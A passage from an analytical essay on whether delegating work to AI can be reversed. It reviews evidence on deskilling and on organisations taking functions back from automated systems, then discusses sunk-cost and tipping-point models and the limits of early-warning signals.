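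The largest obstacle to this research is that AI has mostly become better and cheaper. Researchers can wait for a price rise, a court ruling or the withdrawal of a product, or they could raise the internal price of AI in randomly chosen departments and later lower it again.

### Students and other learners

Lost skill is one reason people might not take work back from AI even if conditions return to what they were before they delegated it. How much this matters depends on how fast people regain the skill, but most trials have measured only the loss.

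In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand high-school students GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. An ordinary chat interface raised practice grades by 48 per cent, and a tutor with prompts designed to protect learning raised them by 127 per cent. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used the ordinary interface scored 17 per cent lower than students who had never had access. The tutor largely prevented this loss. According to Tech & Learning's *High School Math Students Used a GPT-4 AI Tutor*, the tutor's users did about as well on the exam as the control group.

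These students were still learning the material, so the 17 per cent measures skill they failed to gain rather than skill they lost. The reported results end with the exam, so they do not show how quickly the students could have caught up. The tutor group had no deficit to recover from, although Park and colleagues cite it as an example of full recovery.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found that adults did worse without AI after using it for only 10 to 15 minutes. In their first experiment, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar that had each solution ready. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. Participants who had used AI solved 57 per cent of these, compared with 74 per cent in the control group.

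Part of that gap may come from how the researchers excluded people who could not do fractions. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could pass with its help. A second experiment used a pretest instead, and the gap shrank from 17 points to six (71 against 77 per cent). Participants who mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65 per cent, and those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent, though participants chose how to use it.

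The test followed within minutes, and correct answers earned no extra pay, so the participants may have lost patience more than skill. In the first experiment, the AI group also skipped more problems. A test a week later could have distinguished lost patience from lost skill.

Other immediate tests give mixed results. A randomised experiment in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no evidence of harm after the AI was removed, and a modest benefit for less educated participants. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who had played a game with AI did not reliably do better or worse afterwards than people who had played without it, but those who scored highest with AI tended to score lower alone. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic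 puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute unaided, against 3.86 for those who had not asked. Participants chose whether to ask, so the gap may exist because weaker solvers asked more often.

Longer records also lack a recovery period. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study over several weeks in which accuracy declined on new items tested just after AI use, while accuracy before each session did not detectably improve. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses data from a commercial learning platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, and reports that students spent less time on mathematics problems and learned less from them. ChatGPT stayed available throughout, so the data cannot show what would have happened if students had lost access to it.

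### Doctors before, during and after AI

Experienced professionals are a better test of deskilling because they have skill to lose. The most cited study, by Budzyń and others, followed 19 Polish doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. According to Zhou's *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), their hospitals introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and the doctors then used it for some patients and not for others. In examinations without AI, the rate at which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4 per cent in the three months before the introduction to 22.4 per cent in the three months after.

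Zhou points out that the patients differed between the two periods and that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. The average number of adenomas per examination also fell, but not significantly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after exposure to AI.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that added the missing phase. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

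| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results after AI differed significantly from its results before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' loss of skill may fade once they stop using AI, because they were still using it on other patients when researchers measured their unaided work.

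If so, there is little hysteresis in this skill. But the Norwegian doctors did no unaided examinations during the AI phase, so any loss of skill went unmeasured, and there may have been none to recover from. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without, which suggests that they did not rely on it much. The examinations after AI also took place, on average, four to six months later than those with AI, so a brief dip in skill could have ended by then. Sorting the later examinations by the time since AI was removed might reveal such a dip, but there were few of them. Detecting a fall from 28 to 22 per cent takes about 800 examinations in each period, roughly as many as the 19 Polish doctors did without AI in three months. Measuring recovery month by month would take several times as many doctors.

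### Pilots and surgeons

Automation has been part of flying for much longer. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, for a day in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. Only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (which shows the pilot what control movements to make) switched off, and none still practised navigating without the flight computer. Their ability to read instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising failed instruments.

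If claims handling is similar, an insurer's staff would lose their routine skills more slowly than the judgement they need to notice an AI's mistakes. But Casner and colleagues tested only current skill and had no earlier scores for the same pilots, so they could not measure how much skill each had lost. They also did not measure how long lost skill would take to rebuild.

The best evidence on relearning comes from surgery, where trainees stop operating during research or parental leave and AI plays no part. De Andres Crespo, Lykoudis and colleagues (2025), in *Surgery and technical skill decay*, review 41 studies, three of which bear on recovery:

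- Kahol and others tested ten trainees monthly on a simulator. Scores fell from the fourth month, but the trainees needed significantly fewer sessions to regain their baseline than they had needed to reach it.
- Castellvi and others trained 42 residents in keyhole surgery. In the hardest task, 86 per cent needed retraining after six to eight months, but only 48 per cent did at a second test after 11 to 14 months.
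- Kraemer and others taught an emergency airway procedure to 46 US Navy medics. After a year without practice, 14 per cent of those tested still met the standard. In another group, which had a single refresher session, 60 per cent met it after two years.

Faded skill can therefore return with little practice, and it may last longer the second time. This evidence weakens the case for hysteresis through forgetting, but it doesn't refute the models. Kahol's trainees had lost only part of their skill, and in Park and colleagues' model, people also regain a partly lost skill faster than they learn one from scratch.

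Even a full record of relearning would cover only half of the loop, because participants no longer decide how much to delegate when researchers take the AI away. With delegation fixed, Huang and Vishnoi's model has only one stable state, so a test of hysteresis has to let people choose how much to delegate. The logic-puzzle study comes close because it randomly varied what participants paid for AI help. A further study could raise the price for each person in steps and then lower it, to see whether people who gave up AI at one price take it up again at the same price.

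### Organisations that reversed course

Some organisations have taken functions back, or tried to. The table includes older automated systems as well as recent AI, because the question of whether delegation can be reversed is the same for both.

| Case | What people stopped doing | Time until reversal | Were staff still there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-level grades, England, 2020 | Deciding pupils' grades | 4 days | Yes, teachers had already submitted grades |
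| Commonwealth Bank of Australia, 2025 | Answering some customer calls | About a month | Yes, the bank offered all 45 their jobs back |
| McDonald's, 2021–2024 | Taking drive-through orders at over 100 US restaurants | About 3 years | Yes, crews worked alongside the system |
| Klarna, 2024–2025 | Handling about two-thirds of customer chats | 15 months, in part | The company recruited new ones |
| Michigan unemployment agency, 2013–2015 | Deciding whether claimants had committed fraud | 22 months | Only in part |
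| Robodebt, Australia, 2016–2019 | Checking welfare debts before demanding payment | Over 3 years | Too few for the volume |
| Dutch childcare benefits, 2013–2020 | Choosing which claims to check | About 7 years | Yes, officials still decided each case |

Reversals were fastest where the people who had done the work were still in place. In England, an algorithm set about 39 per cent of A-level grades below teachers' assessments. The government could switch to those assessments within days because schools had already submitted them. Commonwealth Bank cut 45 jobs after introducing a voice bot that it believed had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The union objected that calls were rising and that team leaders had to answer phones. The bank conceded that the jobs had not been redundant and apologised.

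Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known case of a company reversing its delegation to AI, but the share of work it delegated hardly fell. In February 2024 it reported that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that the focus on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people so that customers could always reach a human. By November the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents.

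Michigan's unemployment agency let software decide fraud cases without human review and, according to press reports, cut about a third of its staff at the same time. When the state later reviewed some 22,000 of these decisions, it found that 93 per cent were wrong. People began reviewing the software's findings again in August 2015, but correcting the old ones took years.

Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts by spreading a person's annual income evenly over the year, which misrepresented the earnings of anyone with irregular work. Officers had previously investigated about 20,000 cases a year, and the automated scheme at its height sent about 20,000 letters a week. No plausible number of officers could have handled that volume, so when the scheme ended, much of the work stopped instead of returning to people. In 2020 the government promised to refund A$721 million to 373,000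 people. It later agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation, and a further A$475 million in 2025.

Such sums compensate for the harm a system did and do not cover the cost of hiring people to do the work again. But liability can also delay a reversal. An agency that stops using the system admits that its earlier decisions may have been wrong, and the amount it could owe grows with every new decision. This creates a form of hysteresis within a single agency, even if its staff have kept all their skills.

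In the Netherlands, an algorithm scored benefit claims for risk, and officials then demanded that parents repay entire benefits over small errors. The tax authority switched off the scoring in 2020 without having to replace any caseworkers. Compensation for tens of thousands of parents was still under way five years later and has cost billions of euros. Much of the harm came from harsh rules that people applied, so letting officials select the cases again would not have prevented it.

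None of these cases measures a gap between the conditions for delegating a function and those for taking it back. The bank misjudged how many calls its bot would save, and Robodebt was unlawful. Both problems existed from the start, and the organisation or a court later recognised them. The cases show that an organisation can take a function back within weeks if the staff and records remain, so delegating on paper can be much easier to reverse than dismissing a department.

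### Cases that nobody hears about

Failed attempts to take functions back seldom make news. A company that tries to rebuild a claims department and cannot find the people has no reason to announce the failure, and one that knows it could not find them may never try. If, for example, half of all attempts succeed, and the public learns of one success in five but only one failure in 50, then 91 per cent of the known attempts are successes.

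Quiet successes also go unreported, for example when a firm lets a licence lapse and its staff carry on, but these tend to be small trials in which nobody had yet lost a job. In a 2025 survey by Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software, 39 per cent of business leaders said they had made staff redundant because of AI, and 55 per cent of those thought they had made wrong decisions about the redundancies. If these figures are even roughly right, there should be many more attempts at reversal than the few the press has covered.

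Researchers could avoid the bias by selecting organisations that are starting to delegate tasks to AI and following all of them. In a yearly business survey, they could ask whether a firm had returned any task from AI to people, whether it had tried to and failed, and how many of the new staff had done the work before.

### A gap without any feedback

Even a well-measured gap would not prove that firms influence one another. In *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (1989), the economist Avinash Dixit studied a single firm that pays an unrecoverable cost to enter a market, and perhaps another to leave it, while the price of its product moves unpredictably. The firm waits to enter until the price is well above its running costs, because the price might fall again. After entering, it tolerates losses for a while, because the price might recover and leaving would mean paying to enter again.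 At prices between the entry and exit points, the firm stays in the market if it has already entered and stays out if it has not.

Delegation has similar costs. An insurer pays for software and redundancies when it delegates, and for recruitment and training when it goes back. Let v be what delegation saves per year, K the cost of switching in either direction and r the interest rate. If v moves up and down without a trend, with a standard deviation of σ over one year, Dixit's reasoning gives a simple rule. The insurer delegates when v rises to h and takes the work back when v falls to −h, where

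h − tanh(βh)/β = rK, with β = √(2r)/σ.

Without uncertainty, h is rK, the yearly interest on the switching cost. The table gives h at an interest rate of 5 per cent for a claims department that costs 100 a year to run with people.

| Switching cost K | No uncertainty | σ = 2 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 5.4 | 14.8 |

In the last case, the insurer delegates only once AI saves 14.8 a year, and goes back only once AI costs 14.8 a year more than people. The gap between these two points is almost 30 per cent of the department's budget, even though the insurer ignores its rivals and its staff lose no skills. Cutting the switching cost by 90 per cent narrows the gap by only a little more than half, so low switching costs do not rule out this explanation. If experienced staff move to other jobs after the switch, going back becomes more expensive and the gap widens.

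Such insurers stay as they are while v lies between −h and h, like the firms held back by complements within their own operations. A population of them therefore has no recovery rate that could fall before a switch.

Two comparisons could separate sunk costs from feedback between firms. If only sunk costs matter, an insurer's return point should be the same whether few or many of its rivals delegate. Established insurers should also keep their AI if it becomes slightly more expensive than people, while a new insurer, which has to set up a claims department either way, should hire people. If feedback between firms sustains delegation, the new insurer would choose AI too. It might also choose AI because it could not find experienced claims staff, but this would still be feedback, since its rivals' delegation would have caused the shortage.

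## Switching without slowing down, and slowing down without switching

Suppose that delegation in some industry does have two stable states, though the evidence is thin. Recovery from small disturbances would slow before a switch only if outside conditions gradually weakened the old state. In *Tipping points in open systems*, Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011) distinguish this case from two others, in which random fluctuations push a system out of a state that has not weakened, or conditions change too fast for the system to follow. Their examples come from climate science, but the definitions apply to any system with a changing input.

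### Small populations can switch by chance

In the Brock–Durlauf model, βJ measures social influence and βh the private incentive to delegate. At βJ = 1.5 and βh = 0.1, about 10 per cent of organisations delegate, and the population moves to the high-delegation state if the share rises above about 40 per cent. Small disturbances fade at a rate of 0.46, whether there are ten organisations or ten thousand.

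The number of organisations determines how often chance produces a large disturbance. If each organisation reconsiders once a year on average and conditions never change, the average time to reach a majority for delegation is about 180 years with 50 organisations, 43 years with 20, and 24 years with ten. The recovery rate does not fall during this time, because nothing about the population has changed.

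These waits are probably too short, because real organisations reverse their choices less readily than those in the model. Unequal size could shorten the waits, however, if firms give more weight to larger rivals. A single insurer with a third of the market could then raise the share from 10 to 43 per cent by switching, and lead the rest to follow. A few powerful states that watch one another closely are in a similar position.

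Slowing recovery still gives some information about this risk. As Boettiger and colleagues point out, worsening conditions also make a disturbance of a given size more likely to cross the boundary. A fast recovery therefore makes a chance switch less likely in a large population, but gives little reassurance in a small one.

Financial markets are a human system with a long record of crashes. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down* reports that markets did not recover more slowly from disturbances before they crashed. Variability rose before every known crash, but it also rose strongly on seven occasions when no crash followed.

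### When conditions change faster than organisations

Critical slowing down assumes that the population stays close to its stable state while that state moves. Ashwin and colleagues calculate that if the stable state moves at a steady speed v and deviations fade at a constant rate λ, the population lags behind by v/λ. If the stable share rises by two percentage points a year and λ is 0.4 per year, actual delegation is five points behind.

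The lag grows near a fold, where recovery is slow and the stable state moves quickly. In the simulations in the table, βJ = 1.5, each population starts at its low stable state of 7 per cent with βh = 0, and organisations reconsider once a year on average. The recovery rate is how fast a slightly disturbed population rejoins an undisturbed one under the same changing conditions.

| Rise in βh per year | Years until the fold | Delegation at the fold | Recovery rate at the fold | Years from the fold to 50% delegation |
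|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 21 | 14% | 0.23 | 11 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 11% | 0.34 | 5.5 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 8% | 0.41 | 3 |

If conditions changed infinitely slowly, delegation would be 21 per cent at the fold, where the low state disappears, and the recovery rate would be zero. In the fastest simulation, the rate has fallen only from 0.61 to 0.41 at that point. An observer watching for it to approach zero would not have seen this happen even a year after the fold.

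The switch also comes further past the fold when the control parameter changes faster. The fold is at βh = 0.21 in both the slowest and the fastest simulation, but delegation passes 50 per cent at 0.31 in the slowest and 0.80 in the fastest. *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021) describes this delay in other systems and adds that noise makes its timing highly variable.

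The delay leaves time to prevent the switch. According to *Rate and memory effects in bifurcation-induced tipping* (2023), reversing the change in conditions can still work while the system follows the state that has disappeared. In the middle simulation, delegation takes almost four years after the fold to pass 25 per cent. If a regulator returned βh to 0.2 before then, delegation would settle at about 18 per cent, but doing so later would not prevent the switch.

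In this model, raising βh faster only postpones a switch, because delegation lags below the low stable state, while the boundary of that state's basin lies above it. Ashwin and colleagues are more concerned with rate-induced tipping, in which conditions change so fast that a system leaves a state even though that state never loses its stability.

The skill model of Huang and Vishnoi allows this. Suppose a person with a skill of 0.8 delegates 30 per cent of her tasks to an AI with a skill of 0.5. She can delegate up to 62 per cent at that level and still recover, so she is on her way back to full skill. If an AI with a skill of 0.8 suddenly replaces the old one, the limit drops to 11 per cent and she ends up delegating everything. Had the AI improved slowly, she would have cut her delegation in time. Full skill remains a stable state throughout, so a fully skilled colleague would show no sign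 of an approaching fold. *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping* (2015) finds that variance and autocorrelation (the similarity of successive measurements) rise in such cases, but only after the point at which the stable state moves fastest.

### How fast conditions change and how long the record is

Van der Bolt, van Nes and Scheffer (2021), in *No warning for slow transitions*, measured how often a warning is detectable before a fold. They simulated a harvested population 100 times at each of several speeds and tested whether variance and autocorrelation rose significantly. When harvesting increased at the slowest rate, both indicators rose significantly in every run. At eight times that rate, they did so in only 60 to 68 per cent of runs. Slowing the population itself also made warnings rarer. At a fifth of its normal speed, about 40 per cent of runs gave a significant warning,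 compared with roughly 90 per cent at full speed.

Even the fastest of these increases in harvesting took 500 time steps. A quarterly survey of delegation would produce only about 16 observations in the four years before the fold in the middle simulation. Over those years, the correlation between one quarter and the next would rise from 0.86 to 0.92. An estimate of this correlation from eight quarters has a standard error of nearly 0.2, so nobody could detect the change.

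Fast change can sometimes make warning signals stronger. In *Rate of forcing and the forecastability of critical transitions*, Clements and Ozgul (2016) compared simulated records of equal length and found stronger signals when conditions changed faster, because the population moved further towards collapse in the same time. When slow change also meant a longer record, the slow cases gave the stronger signals. Van der Bolt and colleagues found fast change harder to detect even with equal numbers of observations, so the two studies disagree about records of fixed length. Both studies used far more observations than any existing series on delegation contains.

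### AI progress and organisational time

METR, which tests AI systems, tracks the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) put the doubling time at about four months.

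Organisations change much more slowly. Software contracts often run for three years, and some public ones for five. Three years after ChatGPT's release, fewer than 2 per cent of US firms had handed more than a few tasks to AI. Even if organisations reconsider every year, a small deviation at βh = 0.1 takes a year and a half to halve. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows more than twentyfold in that time.

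This comparison exaggerates how fast the private case for delegation improves. A model that can work on software for eight hours instead of one may be no better at settling flood claims, and liability or the cost of checking may not change. The relevant speed is how fast βh rises, which nobody has measured. If the share of organisations that would delegate on their own judgement grew by five percentage points a year from an even split, βh would rise by about 0.1 a year and reach the fold in two years. That pace seems modest, given that the share of US firms reporting AI use rose by seven points in less than a year, though not all of that use is necessarily delegation.

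Slower reviews make the mismatch worse. If βh rose by 0.05 a year and organisations reconsidered only every four years, the population would behave as it does in the fastest simulation, but everything would take four times as long. Delegation would pass 50 per cent about 12 years after the fold, and measurements taken before the fold would cover roughly one round of decisions.

### A switch that arrives from elsewhere

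Recovery also doesn't slow when the response curve has a jump, for example when firms have identical thresholds or adjust at a constant rate towards whichever option pays better. The same is true, less obviously, of an industry spread over many regions.

Boettiger and colleagues describe vegetation models in which a change in one place can spread across a whole landscape once rainfall passes a value called the Maxwell point. This value may be far from the fold at which any single place would change by itself. Suppose that insurers respond to others in their own and neighbouring regions, with βJ = 1.5. The Maxwell point is at βh = 0 because the model treats the two options alike. Above it, a region that has switched to delegation can lead its neighbours to switch, and they can do the same to theirs, if the links between regions are strong enough. The recovery rate in a region that has not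 yet been reached is still about 0.6, so an observer trying to anticipate the switch would have to watch the edge of the regions that have already changed.

An observer can also measure the wrong variable. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, studied ecological models with several variables in which the usual indicators give no warning before a fold. In a model of juveniles, adults and predators, the warning appeared only among juveniles, and only when random disturbances affected them alone rather than all three groups. An agency that monitored skill scores in Park and colleagues' model would have a similar problem, since the slowing there appears in delegation.

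### Slowing before a smooth change

Slowing can also occur before a continuous change, so it is an error to conclude from slowing alone that a switch is coming. Kéfi, Dakos and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions*, using a model of vegetation under increasing grazing. They varied how much vegetation the land could support. At a value of 10, the vegetation collapsed at a fold, with hysteresis. At 5.2, it declined sharply but continuously, and at 2 it declined smoothly.

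The recovery rate fell to zero at the fold and almost to zero in the sharp but continuous case. In the smooth case it fell to a minimum above zero and then rose again. Variance and autocorrelation increased in all three cases, though less steeply in the smooth one. Slowing recovery therefore does not prove that a system has alternative stable states. Kéfi and colleagues conclude that it shows growing sensitivity to disturbances, whatever kind of change the system is approaching.

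Delegation at βJ = 0.8 behaves like the smooth case. An observer who sees its recovery rate fall from 0.47 to 0.25 cannot tell from that drop alone whether the rate will keep falling to zero.

The level of delegation can help, provided that the model is right. In the Brock–Durlauf model, the recovery rate λ at a stable share x satisfies

λ = 1 − 4βJx(1 − x), so βJ = (1 − λ)/[4x(1 − x)].

A recovery rate of 0.25 implies βJ ≈ 1.5 at 15 per cent delegation, which allows two stable states, but βJ ≈ 0.8 at 40 per cent, which rules them out. The formula depends on how thresholds are spread across the population, so an observer can't conclude much from the recovery rate without knowing the shape of the response curve.

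Dutta, Sharma and Abbott (2017) reached a similar conclusion in *Robustness of early warning signals for catastrophic and non-catastrophic transitions* by rerunning several of the same models with random disturbances that grew with the population and lasted for some time. The indicators generally still worked before a fold but were unreliable before other kinds of change. They think researchers need to know the mechanism before they can use the signals. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always show the signals without any critical transition. The ageing market in Arthur's urn gives a similar false alarm, since its recovery slows only because old choices accumulate.

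### Past switches are a biased test

A test of the warning can mislead if it collects functions that moved abruptly to AI and checks whether recovery had slowed beforehand. Boettiger and Hastings (2012) show why in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*. They simulated populations that die out if their numbers fall below a threshold. Outside conditions stayed constant, so no fold was approaching, but 266 populations collapsed by chance. Just before collapse, these were more likely to show rising variance and autocorrelation than the simulated populations as a whole.

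This happens because a population that leaves a stable state by chance must do so quickly, through a run of steps in the same direction. Successive observations then resemble one another and stray far from the average, which looks like slow recovery. Boettiger and Hastings instead fitted a model of an approaching fold to each of the 266 records and got no false alarms, but they do not claim that this method is immune to the bias.

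Boettiger and Hastings (2013), in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, found the same pattern in a system with only one stable state when they selected runs with unusually large deviations. So the pattern is not even evidence that a second state exists. It also comes too late to be much use. The wait for a deviation of size L grows as exp(L²/σ²), where σ is the noise strength, but the deviation itself lasts only about as long as an ordinary return from the same distance.

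Histories of technology are prone to this bias because people write about the technologies that took off. *A dynamic systems approach to harness the potential of social tipping* (2023) finds that the literature tends to present social tipping as narrative, with evidence from limited settings or expert opinion. It gives the adoption of electric vehicles as an example. Researchers could avoid the bias, as with attempts to take functions back, by following many comparable functions from the start, including those that people never hand over.

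### Nine lakes

Lakes have better records than almost any social system, and they were among the first places where ecologists looked for alternative stable states. In 2023 a group of ecologists tested the indicators on long plankton records from nine lakes. They first looked for signs of a true fold, including an abrupt change, two separate clusters of values and a matching break in the response to outside conditions. Only four lakes met these criteria, each in only one of its plant and animal plankton, and several other abrupt changes did not meet them.

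The researchers then had 44 series that were heading for such a transition and 242 that were not. The best method, which combined several series from the same lake, had an estimated 59 per cent chance of classifying a monthly record correctly and a 71 per cent chance for a yearly one. Both uncertainty ranges included 50 per cent, which is what guessing would achieve. The standard method, which follows one series through a moving window, had only a 29 per cent chance on yearly records. These results also overstate the methods' accuracy, because the researchers chose the data preparation that worked best on the lakes with transitions.

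A neural network recognised 92 per cent of the approaching transitions in monthly data, but it also wrongly flagged 80 per cent of the other series. With 44 series approaching a transition and 242 not, about five in six of its alarms would be false. For delegation, the proportion of false alarms would depend on how many functions are near a fold, and nobody knows that number.

*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) uses Bayes' theorem to make the same point about honeybee colonies. The chance of seeing a signal before a collapse differs from the chance of a collapse after a signal, and a beekeeper needs to know the second. The study therefore examines four questions in order: whether a colony can tip, whether tipping would produce slowing, whether the available data could reveal that slowing, and whether the signal separates colonies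 that collapse from those that survive. It found that hive temperature gave no warning a beekeeper could act on, even though sensors can record temperature far more often than any survey can measure delegation.
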